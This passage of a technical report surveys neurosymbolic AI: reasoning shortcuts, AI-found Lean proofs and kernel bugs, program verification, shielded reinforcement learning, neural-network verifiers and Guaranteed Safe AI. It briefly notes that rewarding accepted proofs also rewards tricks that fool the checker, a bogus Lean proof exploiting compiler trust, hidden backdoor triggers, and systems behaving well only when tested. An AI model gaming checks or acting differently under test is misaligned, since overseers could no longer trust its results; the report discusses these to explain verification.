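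Engineers can also look for shortcuts before training. Bortolotti and colleagues' program countrss counts the readings that fit a given rule and data set. For a rule that three concepts must all be true, it finds 6 when the data cover every combination, and 48 or 336 when there is only one example. The program doesn't work on BDD-OIA, the data set with real photographs. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) analyses the driving tasks, but from eight hand-made scenes, which may overstate the number of shortcuts. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) notes that a definition based on symmetries in the rules must be adapted to fit these tasks, and that different adaptations give different results. Such counts are useful for spotting a risky task, but less useful for comparing two realistic ones.

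### Larger models

The experiments that established these methods used small networks. DeepProbLog's digit reader has about 44,000 weights, and the language model PaLM 540B has about 12 million times as many. Size is one obstacle to using these methods with language models. Another is that the logic program needs a fixed list of concepts with a probability for each, but a language model produces free text. The 2025 overview discusses language models among its extensions and open problems. Belle and Marcus expect language models to lead to more systems in which the neural and symbolic parts work separately, as they do when a model translates a question for a solver.

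One related technique does work on language models. Chiatti and colleagues describe how a program can give zero probability to every output that would violate a grammar. This can ensure, for example, that a model produces only well-formed code, though the code may still be incorrect.

*Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) tested models that take in both pictures and text, including on the synthetic street scenes. Fine-tuning a model to go straight from the picture to the permitted actions did not reliably teach it the traffic rules, but it did help the model recognise objects in unfamiliar scenes. The paper therefore suggests that hybrid systems would benefit from using fine-tuned models for recognition and keeping the rules explicit. A large model may also be better at recognising pedestrians from the start than a network that learns only from "stop" and "go", but engineers would still have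 to check its concepts against labelled images.

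## Proofs found by networks and checked by machine

Each symbol in a formal proof has an exact definition, so it cannot be misread the way a network can mistake a pedestrian for a red light. A program can also check every step of the proof. A neural network can therefore still be useful even if most of the proofs it proposes are wrong, as long as the checking program is reliable.

The check matters most for long proofs, where small chances of error add up as they do in long plans. One of the proofs described below uses 29,511 theorems. If each had a 99.9% chance of being right, about 30 would probably be wrong.

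### Lean and its kernel

Most recent work of this kind uses Lean, a programming language for mathematics. According to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Leonardo de Moura introduced it at Microsoft in 2013. Its main library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that later proofs can cite. The parcel example from the start of the report looks like this in Lean:

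```
theorem parcel_goes_to_leeds
    (Parcel : Type) (p : Parcel)
    (InVan ToLeeds : Parcel → Prop)
    (rule : ∀ x, InVan x → ToLeeds x)
    (fact : InVan p) :
    ToLeeds p :=
  rule p fact
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement that if every parcel in the van goes to Leeds and parcel p is in the van, then p goes to Leeds. The last line is the proof.

Lean treats a statement as a type, in the sense in which "whole number" is the type of 3, and a proof as an expression of that type. A small program, the kernel, works out the type of the proof and compares it with the statement:

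1. `rule` applies to every parcel, so `rule p` has the type `InVan p → ToLeeds p`.
2. `fact` has the type `InVan p`, which is what stands before the arrow.
3. `rule p fact` therefore has the type `ToLeeds p`, which is the conclusion.

If the last line were only `fact`, its type would be `InVan p` and Lean would reject the proof.

People and models rarely write proofs in this bare form. They use tactics, commands that search for the detailed steps, and Lean turns the result into a complete proof for the kernel to check. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that soundness does not depend on the tactics, so a faulty tactic may fail to find a proof, but the kernel will still reject an invalid one. In their MIT lecture notes, *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) consider this design a natural fit for AI because the kernel can check a proof without anyone having to trust whoever wrote it.

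### AlphaGeometry

Belle and Marcus present two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, as major successes of the hybrid approach. AlphaGeometry combines a language model with a deduction engine that applies geometric rules to the known facts until nothing new follows. It does not use Lean.

Many geometry proofs need a point that is not in the problem statement. Suppose a triangle ABC has equal sides AB and AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. If the engine cannot find a proof, the language model suggests a new point, such as D, the midpoint of BC. The engine can now compare triangles ABD and ACD. AB equals AC, BD equals CD, and the two triangles share AD, so they are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal. If the new point does not lead to a proof, the model tries another.

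In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained the model without human proofs. A program drew random diagrams, used the engine to deduce what it could, and traced each conclusion back to the points needed to prove it. Points that appeared in the proof but not in the conclusion became training examples of useful additions.

AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 test problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main competition for school students. The average gold medallist would have solved 25.9. The best earlier program solved 10 using Wu's method, which turns a diagram into polynomial equations and tests algebraically whether the conclusion follows.

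Later work found much stronger symbolic competitors. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) retested Wu's method and combined it with older deduction programs, using a laptop and allowing five minutes per problem. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) presented HAGeo, a system that adds points to the diagram using hand-written rules of thumb.

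| System | Neural network? | Problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's deduction engine alone | No | 14 |
| Wu's method, retested | No | 15 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine with hand-written rules for adding points | No | 18 |
| Wu's method with older deduction programs | No | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | Yes | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry together with Wu's method | Yes | 27 |
| HAGeo | No | 28 |

The language model raised the engine's score from 14 to 25, but HAGeo shows that a network was not necessary on these problems. Olympiad geometry suits symbolic programs unusually well because a short list of rules covers most of it. Other branches of mathematics have far more possible next steps and no comparable list of rules for choosing among them.

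### AlphaProof and the 2024 olympiad

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a system that works in Lean and can attempt any problem stated in it. A language model first translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements, many of them variants of the same problem. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove each statement, and training strengthened the choices that had led to accepted proofs. Mistranslations did little harm because a statement that differs from the original problem is still usable for training.

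During a proof, Lean displays what remains to be proved. The network suggests tactics and estimates how far each resulting position is from a finished proof, and a search program explores the most promising ones, much as AlphaGo explores moves. For a very hard problem, the system generates many variants and trains on them before returning to the original.

Experts translated the six problems of the 2024 olympiad into formal language by hand. AlphaProof solved three of them, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved completely. AlphaGeometry 2, an improved version of the geometry system, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, which is silver-medal level and one point short of gold. Neither system solved either of the two combinatorics problems. AlphaProof took up to three days per problem, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

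### Gold medals without a proof checker

A year later, language models did better without a formal system. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model and an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each solved five of that year's six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both read the questions and wrote the proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limits. Harmonic, an AI company, also reached gold level that summer with Aristotle, a system that proves theorems in Lean.

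Networks therefore do not need a symbolic component to find proofs at olympiad level. But people had to read the 2025 proofs to score them. Olympiad officials graded Google's, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's. Grading by hand is feasible for six problems whose solutions are a few pages long.

It is much harder for the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, reports that OpenAI has since retracted three of them because of a sign error. None of the three came with Lean code. Three retractions are too few to compare error rates, but Lean's kernel catches mistakes of this kind, which a tired reader can miss.

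A checker may also help models find proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude, the company's model, seems to use partial Lean proofs to test its ideas while working on new results. This observation does not come from a controlled comparison, so it does not show how much the checker contributes.

### Three large proofs of 2026

Until recently, people had to write formal proofs largely by hand. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In 2026 AI agents produced much longer formal proofs in a few weeks.

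| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Classification of finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Anthropic | Axiom Math |
| Time | 11 days | 24 days |
| Agents | Dozens | Dozens |
| Human direction | One-line goal and occasional advice on priorities | Engineers and mathematicians directed the agents |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | 43.1 million |

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995, and the agents followed a simplified version of it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* notes that people wrote no mathematics during the run, and the only Lean they wrote was the goal. They gave advice such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon".

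The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the project. They succeeded with Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a map of theorem statements and shows which proofs depend on which. An agent could pick one statement, prove it by assuming the statements it depended on, and leave those for others to prove. Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, an agent found a counterexample to a lemma that another agent had approved because it had argued a case instead of calculating it. If nobody had noticed, the error would probably have wasted work, since a false lemma has no valid proof.

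The platform labeled a theorem "Proved" after compiling its proof separately, assuming that the statements it relied on were true. Two theorems could in principle each rely on the other and both pass. Anthropic therefore rebuilt all 29,511 theorems as a single project, and two outside tools rechecked the result.

The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. Every finite group, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, breaks down into simple groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the project had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published proof. The most substantial one concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups,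 formalized in Lean* that they found an issue in a published argument and took another route.

Both projects formalized theorems that mathematicians already accepted. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), settled an open question and came with a Lean version. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing.

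### Whether the statement says what was meant

A checked proof establishes the formal statement, which may not be the theorem that people have in mind. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. In slightly different notation, it reads:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z k : ℕ, 2 < k → x^k + y^k ≠ z^k
```

The statement is false because ℕ, Lean's type of natural numbers, includes zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the definition because it is well formed. This mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody could prove the result. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because it can be proved. If the code covered only fourth powers, a case Fermat himself could have proved, Lean would accept a proof of that case alone.

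Anthropic's theorem is easy to check in this respect. Its statement uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. A tool called comparator confirmed that the agents had proved exactly the statement in a separate reference file. The project also derives Mathlib's own version of the theorem. An odd definition in the 13 million lines could have made the proof harder to find, but it could not have changed what the final theorem states.

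The classification is different because its statement must define all the groups on the list. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and most of the 26 exceptional groups are not yet in Mathlib. In November 2026, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. The best evidence that they were correct was that the proof had succeeded. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. This argument is good but incomplete, because a list with an extra entry could still contain every simple group.

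Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not promised that it would. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only Corollary 5.4. A reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily think that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, raise the further problem that the formal proof may take a different route from the written one, even if the statement is right. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. In such cases the formal theorem still holds, but its proof gives no assurance about the written argument, which is the one mathematicians read and build on.

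Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical language is, in general, even harder than the halting problem (whether a given program will ever stop), which no computer can solve for every program. So no program can perfectly translate every possible text. A mathematician can still read one particular statement and decide that it is correct, as people have done with Fermat's.

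### Axioms and errors in the checker

Every proof eventually rests on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* lists three standard ones:

- `propext` treats two statements as equal if each implies the other.
- `Classical.choice` allows a proof to pick an element from any collection that is not empty.
- `Quot.sound` allows a proof to treat equivalent objects as equal, as 1/2 and 2/4 are equal fractions.

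The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on and shows whether its proof relies on `sorry`, a placeholder that lets an author leave a gap. The Fermat proof uses only the three standard axioms and no `sorry`.

The check marks in Lean's editor do not guarantee that a proof is valid. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, shows a bogus proof of a few lines with the usual blue marks beside it. The proof uses an operation that extracts a tiny piece of text from an impossibly distant position. By Lean's logical definition the result is empty, but the compiled program returned the whole text. Any statement can be derived from this contradiction. The command `#print axioms` exposes the trick because it lists an extra axiom that amounts to trusting the compiler.

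Errors in the kernel are more serious. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture says that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number N with 3N + 1 always leads to 1. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, De Moura (2026) traces the false proof to a missing check in the kernel's treatment of certain nested definitions. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), even comparator could not protect against the bug. The developers fixed it within an hour of receiving a short example.

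The false proof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written kernel, because of an unrelated bug that its developers had just fixed. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) objects that Lean puts too much into its kernel, and knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that the main kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported several more kernel bugs, found in a deliberate search with an AI system, and nanoda caught all of them. A second checker therefore helps against known types of error, but anyone who wants a false proof to pass can look for a bug in each checker.

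*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. The proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, and the official kernel checked the proof, so some circularity remains. Because the compiler could also have faults, there is a second version in another programming language. One command now runs a proof through all the kernels supplied with Lean. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026.

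Breitner had not seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. Even so, the official guidance puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones. That seems sensible, because training that rewards accepted proofs also rewards any trick that gets a proof accepted.

### Whether anyone understands the proof

According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard, who has a grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, said that Anthropic's result shows what formalization can now do but adds nothing to our knowledge of mathematics. Mathematicians already understood Wiles's argument and would learn little from the formal version, which Anthropic published without comments. By Claude's own assessment, which Anthropic also published, about two in five theorem statements are word-for-word copies of statements in other files,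 and several famous theorems appear only in the restricted versions that the proof needs.

A proof's form also affects who can check and reuse it. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores before he could confirm that the code compiled. When Anthropic moved the project to a newer version of Lean, 26% of the proof files changed and 19% needed individual repair. Buzzard's own project at Imperial College London is slower and still assumes some results from the 1980s, but its members write it for people to read and extend.

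A new theorem may have a proof that nobody understands at first. The kernel can then establish that the theorem is true, but not why. This is enough for someone who only needs the result, for example to rely on a bound in software. Mathematicians usually want the reasons too, because a method they understand may solve other problems. But formalization can add to understanding by showing where a published argument fails, as it did with the Unbalanced Group Theorem.

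### Proving programs correct

The same division of labour works for software. Tests run a program on some inputs, whereas a proof covers all of them. Loops are the main difficulty because a program may repeat a loop any number of times. A proof therefore needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts, stays true after every repetition, and implies the desired result when the loop ends.

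Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*, give a short C program equivalent to this one, in which y starts with an unknown value:

```
int x = 1;
int y = unknown();
while (x <= 10) {
    y = 10 - x;
    x = x + 1;
}
assert(y < 10);
```

Their system, VerIbMC, first tries simple comparisons such as x ≥ 1. A verification program, ESBMC, uses a solver to confirm that this one always holds, but it is too weak to prove anything about y. A language model may then propose "y = 0, and either x = 1 or x + y = 11". ESBMC rejects the proposal, because y need not be 0 at the start. VerIbMC splits it into parts and finds that the second part holds on its own:

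- Before the loop, x is 1.
- Each round sets y to 10 − x and then adds 1 to x, so x + y = 11.
- When the loop ends, x is at least 11, so y is at most 0 and therefore less than 10.

The model's proposal was wrong, but the symbolic program could keep the useful half. Pirzada and colleagues tested this on 520 problems. They excluded 21 that no correct method could solve, because the numbers would exceed the range of a machine integer.

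| Model | Solved without symbolic help (of 499) | Solved with symbolic help (of 499) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 307 | 342 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 328 | 352 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 380 | 382 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 409 | 424 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 428 | 431 |

ESBMC checked every answer in both columns, so the table does not compare a hybrid system with a network alone. The second column adds two kinds of help, the comparisons found in advance and the splitting of rejected proposals, and the table does not separate their effects. That column also reports the best of three runs, so the three extra problems for the strongest model may be due to chance, but the 35 extra for Llama are a substantial gain. As in the experiments with company rules, help in producing an answer matters less once the model is good, but the check is still necessary for anyone who wants a proof.

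Unexpectedly, giving the models ESBMC's detailed counterexamples did not improve results and often made them worse, especially for small models. A short list of which statements had passed and which had failed worked better, perhaps because long error reports distract a model from the program.

The proof covers only the specification, `assert(y < 10)`, which the people who compiled the test problems supplied. Neither the model nor ESBMC checks whether it is the right specification. In this program y always ends at 0, but a faulty version that left it at 7 would also pass. In addition, up to 14 of each model's successes hold only if integers can grow without limit, which they cannot in a real C program.

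Fermat's Last Theorem has an agreed statement that fits on one line, but for most software, nobody has written down exactly what the program must do. Programmers can ask a language model to draft this specification along with the code. If the model has misunderstood the task, however, both may contain the same mistake, and a proof checker can then confirm that the code meets the specification even though the program does the wrong thing.

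## Rules that block unsafe actions, and proofs that a system is safe

Many AI systems control things outside the computer, such as valves, cars or aircraft. To prevent a learned controller from taking forbidden actions, engineers can put a filter between the controller and the world, or try to prove that the network never chooses such an action. Both methods need a formal rule, and the filter also needs a model of how the world responds.

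### A shield for a water tank

In reinforcement learning, a controller tries actions and receives rewards or penalties. It may take dangerous actions while learning, and training alone doesn't guarantee that it will stop. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) add a program called a shield, which engineers compute before training starts.

One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The controller opens and closes an inflow valve and has to learn how to save energy. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out every second. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. In linear temporal logic, which adds time to ordinary logic, the rules are:

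```
G (level > 0)
G (level < 100)
G ((open and X closed) → (XX closed and XXX closed))
G ((closed and X open) → (XX open and XXX open))
```

G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", which here is one second later. The third line requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more seconds.

A filter that looked only one second ahead would not be enough. If the valve opens at 95 litres, the tank will contain at most 97 litres after one second, which is still safe. But the valve must stay open for two more seconds, and by then the level could reach 101 litres, which is over the limit. The shield therefore has to avoid every state from which a violation may become unavoidable.

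To find these states, a program treats the problem as a game between the controller and its environment:

1. It combines the rules with the model of the tank, which gives 602 game states.
2. It marks the states that break a rule as lost.
3. It also marks a state as lost if the environment can behave in such a way that every available action leads to a lost state.
4. It repeats the third step until it finds no more lost states.

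The remaining states form the winning region W. If g is the current state, l the latest reading and δ the function that gives the next state, the shield permits the actions

allowed(g, l) = { a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W }

For the tank, in whole litres, this works out as follows:

| Current setting, held for at least three seconds | Level | What the shield permits |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 1 | Only opening |
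| Closed | 2–93 | Either setting |
| Closed | 94–99 | Only staying closed |
| Open | 1–3 | Only staying open |
| Open | 4–97 | Either setting |
| Open | 98–99 | Only closing |

Three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, so opening the valve at 93 litres leads to 99 at most, but opening it at 94 could fill the tank. Three seconds without inflow can remove 3 litres, so the controller may close the valve at 4 litres but not at 3.

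The shield can give the controller a list of permitted actions to choose from, or it can check the action the controller chooses and replace it if it is not permitted. The second arrangement also works with a controller that has finished training, because the shield does not depend on how the controller makes its choices.

### What the shield guarantees and what it costs

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded controller never breaks the rules, even during training, and always has at least one permitted action. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation. Both results apply to any controller, however large its network or poor its training, on three conditions:

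- The model includes everything that the environment can do.
- The readings that the shield receives are correct.
- The system starts in the winning region.

Suppose a faulty pump delivers 3 litres per second. The shield still permits opening the valve at 93 litres, and three seconds later the tank overflows. The proof remains correct because it covers only environments that match the model. In the game, the controller wins once the environment departs from the model. A gauge stuck at 50 litres would cause the same kind of failure. The guarantee also covers only the properties written into the rules, so a controller that wastes energy but keeps the tank between its limits counts as safe.

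In the experiments, shielding did not reduce the controllers' rewards. In a simulated driving task, the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the shield kept a submarine from running out of oxygen without changing the score. In the water tank task, shielded and unshielded controllers both found the best strategy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

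How the shield corrected the controller did affect performance. In one maze with a moving opponent, the controller found the shortest route only when it could propose three ranked actions to the shield and was not penalized for blocked ones. Otherwise, it found a worse route.

These environments were simple, and the researchers had exact models of the mazes. A less precise model can reduce performance more. If engineers knew only that the inflow was at most 10 litres per second, three seconds could add 30 litres, and the shield would have to forbid opening the valve when the tank held more than 69 litres. The guarantee would be just as strong, but the controller could use much less of the tank. Alshiekh and colleagues say the method's main downside is that it needs a model of the environment. A shield that replaces actions also has to stay in place after training, because the controller may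 never have learned to avoid the blocked ones.

### Proofs about the collision-avoidance network ACAS Xu

A shield works without knowledge of the network's internals, while network verification uses the network's weights to try to prove that no input in a given range can produce a forbidden output.

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype used 45 small neural networks with 300 hidden units each. Each network takes five numbers describing the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and outputs scores for five advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or a turn. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved several properties of these networks in *Reluplex*. For example, the advisory is always "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and never "clear of conflict" if the intruder is close and on a collision course.

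As in the check of the parental-leave answer, the verifier looks for a counterexample. It searches for an input within the stated range that gives a forbidden output, and if it can show that none exists, it has proved the property. The difficulty comes from the hidden units, which replace negative numbers with zero. A tiny network illustrates this:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose a verifier must prove that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. Each hidden unit can reach 1, so a quick estimate gives y ≤ 2, which is too loose because the two units cannot both be 1 at once. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. If x is zero or more, h₂ is 0, and if x is negative, h₁ is 0. In both cases y is at most 1, which proves the property.

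Once the verifier has fixed which units are on and which are off, the network is a set of linear equations, and the standard simplex algorithm can search for a solution. But n units have 2^n on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units. Reluplex avoids checking most of these patterns by letting units temporarily break the on-off rule while it searches, repairing the violations one at a time, and splitting a unit into two cases only when necessary. Earlier dedicated tools handled only networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

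The proof shows only that the network won't output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is in the stated position. To prove that the two aircraft won't collide, engineers would also need a model of their movements, the sensors and the response to the advisory.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Katz and colleagues showed that verifying such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, but verifiers have improved greatly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of the field's annual competition, which included 186 queries about ACAS Xu. In the original experiments, these queries took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all of them with a limit of 116 seconds per query.

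The overall winner was α,β-CROWN, which computes bounds on a graphics processor and splits the problem where they are too loose. The table shows some of its results.

| Network | Weights | Queries | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
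| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers were tiny, with two or three layers, but attention is hard to bound and the organisers of that test had removed the easiest images. The 18 queries about VGG16 ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole image. Even VGG16 has only about 1/4,000 as many weights as the language model PaLM 540B.

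For most of the image networks, the property was robustness, meaning that small changes to an image do not change the label the network gives it. For the vision transformers, each colour value could change by at most 1/255, about the smallest step a digital image can record. Such a proof does not show that the network would recognise the same object in fog.

Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but these networks are less accurate. Ordinary networks correctly classify well over 90% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. One network trained for easier verification classified 83.5% correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for only 66.0%. When the network had to tolerate changes four times as large, these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

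#### Errors in the verifiers

The verifiers can also be wrong. In the competition, α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer and another tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94, although this count includes faulty counterexamples as well as false proofs. Each wrong answer lost 150 points, and each right one earned 10. Vibecheck, which Claude Code mostly wrote over two months, came second overall with no recorded errors.

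A lack of recorded errors is weak evidence that all the proofs are sound, because the organisers usually do not know the right answers. They discover a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer queries, far more than the winner. These proofs may be correct, but the test was poorly suited to catching mistakes because its designers had removed most images with known counterexamples. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other tests.

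Lean avoids much of this problem because a small kernel checks the finished proof. Ladner and colleagues describe a similar long-term goal, in which every verifier must supply a proof that another program can check. Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers but computers round. An output very close to a limit may therefore fall on one side of it in the proof and on the other when the network runs.

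#### Language models

The sentence classifiers in the competition show that such proofs are far from covering a language model. One of them is meant to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A language model first turns the question into 30 numbers, and the verifier examines only the small network that classifies those numbers. It checks a box-shaped region that contains several rewordings of the same question. The 662 counterexamples are points in such regions and may not correspond to any real sentence. A proof also does not cover a rewording that the language model places outside the box.

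Verifying a language model for every possible prompt is much harder. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 prompts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model would have to try them all in the worst case. It argues that verification is practical only if the permitted inputs have a formal structure, such as a fixed request form with a few fields. Placing a general limit on how sharply a model's output can change with its input would not solve this, because it would also prevent the sharply focused attention that exact procedures need.

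Verifiers for large networks usually give up completeness. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that they remain sound but may fail to prove a property that holds. Chiatti and colleagues note that guarantees for neural networks often depend on simplified assumptions or heavy computation.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose applying this kind of assurance to much more capable systems. Their approach has three parts:

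- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model, in a form that others can audit.

The water tank example has all three parts on a small scale: a model (the flow rates), a specification (the temporal-logic rules) and a verifier (the program that solves the game). The proofs about ACAS Xu have a specification and a verifier, but no model of the flight.

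The guarantee can be an absolute proof, a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation. Society should ideally decide how much risk is acceptable. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification.

The best argument for proofs is that tests can show that a system is unsafe but can't show that it is safe. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also hide a trigger in a system and make the trigger cryptographically hard to find. A capable system might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. A proof that covers every input in the model doesn't depend on which inputs testers happen to try or on how the system behaves during a test.

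Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the rate fell below 0.4% per decade after engineers developed a better theory. The comparison supports using theory more than it supports using formal proof, since bridge builders also rely on safety margins and inspections. Loads on a bridge are also much easier to describe than the effects of a general-purpose AI system.

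Statistical testing also requires more driving than one of their examples implies. They suggest that if a car drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average would have a 37% chance of passing this test. For 95% confidence, engineers would need about three million miles without a failure. Even then, the result applies only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to autonomous cars.

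Dalrymple worked at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, whose Safeguarded AI programme takes the same general approach.

### The gap between the model and the world

The most serious objection is that nobody has an adequate world model for many of the most important dangers. If an AI system designs a new molecule, the harm the molecule could do depends on how it behaves in living bodies, which biologists often cannot predict. If a chatbot gives personal advice, the outcome depends on what the user does next.

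Dalrymple and colleagues address uncertainty by using many possible models at once, or a cautious model that allows for more than will really happen. A cautious model works for the tank because the flow rates have narrow limits, but it works less well for people. If the model allowed a user to react in any way at all, it would include a harmful reaction to almost every reply, and a shield based on it would block nearly everything. Excluding unlikely reactions would permit more replies, but the guarantee would no longer cover the excluded reactions.

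Writing the specification is a separate problem, because a rule against harming people needs formal definitions of harm and causation. A medicine with side effects harms some patients and saves others, and a doctor who withholds it may also do harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither term is easy to formalise. They point to theoretical proposals, definitions for particular settings, and the possibility of using several specifications together. Several specifications can compensate for one another's errors, but not for a harm that all of them leave out.

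Even a good model and a good specification leave some risk that reality will differ from the model. A simple inequality shows how much this matters:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm in cases the model covers) + P(a case the model does not cover)

If the proof limits the first term to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance of a case that the model does not cover, the limit on the total is still just over 1%. A stronger proof would hardly lower that limit, so engineers have to improve the model. For the competition's drone controller, for example, the designers trained a small network to approximate how the drone moves, and the verifier proved the stability condition under that approximation in 68 of 80 queries. Whether those proofs hold for the real drone depends on how close the approximation is.

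Tests depend on assumptions too, especially the assumption that the system will operate in conditions like those in the test. Dalrymple and colleagues' approach at least requires developers to write such assumptions down, so others can criticise them and a program can check for violations. If the tank's level rose by 3 litres in one second, a monitor could detect that the model was wrong, close the valve and alert an engineer. The warning might come too late, but without a model the monitor would have nothing to compare the reading with.

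Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that above some level of risk, developers should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe. On that view, the lack of a world model is a reason to withhold or restrict a dangerous system, and tests cannot substitute for the model. This position is consistent, but if nobody can model people or biology well enough, it would exclude many of the uses for which companies build general-purpose AI. The approach is most convincing for narrower tasks, such as controlling machinery, where engineers already have good models and can state the dangers precisely.

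### Rules for agents that use tools

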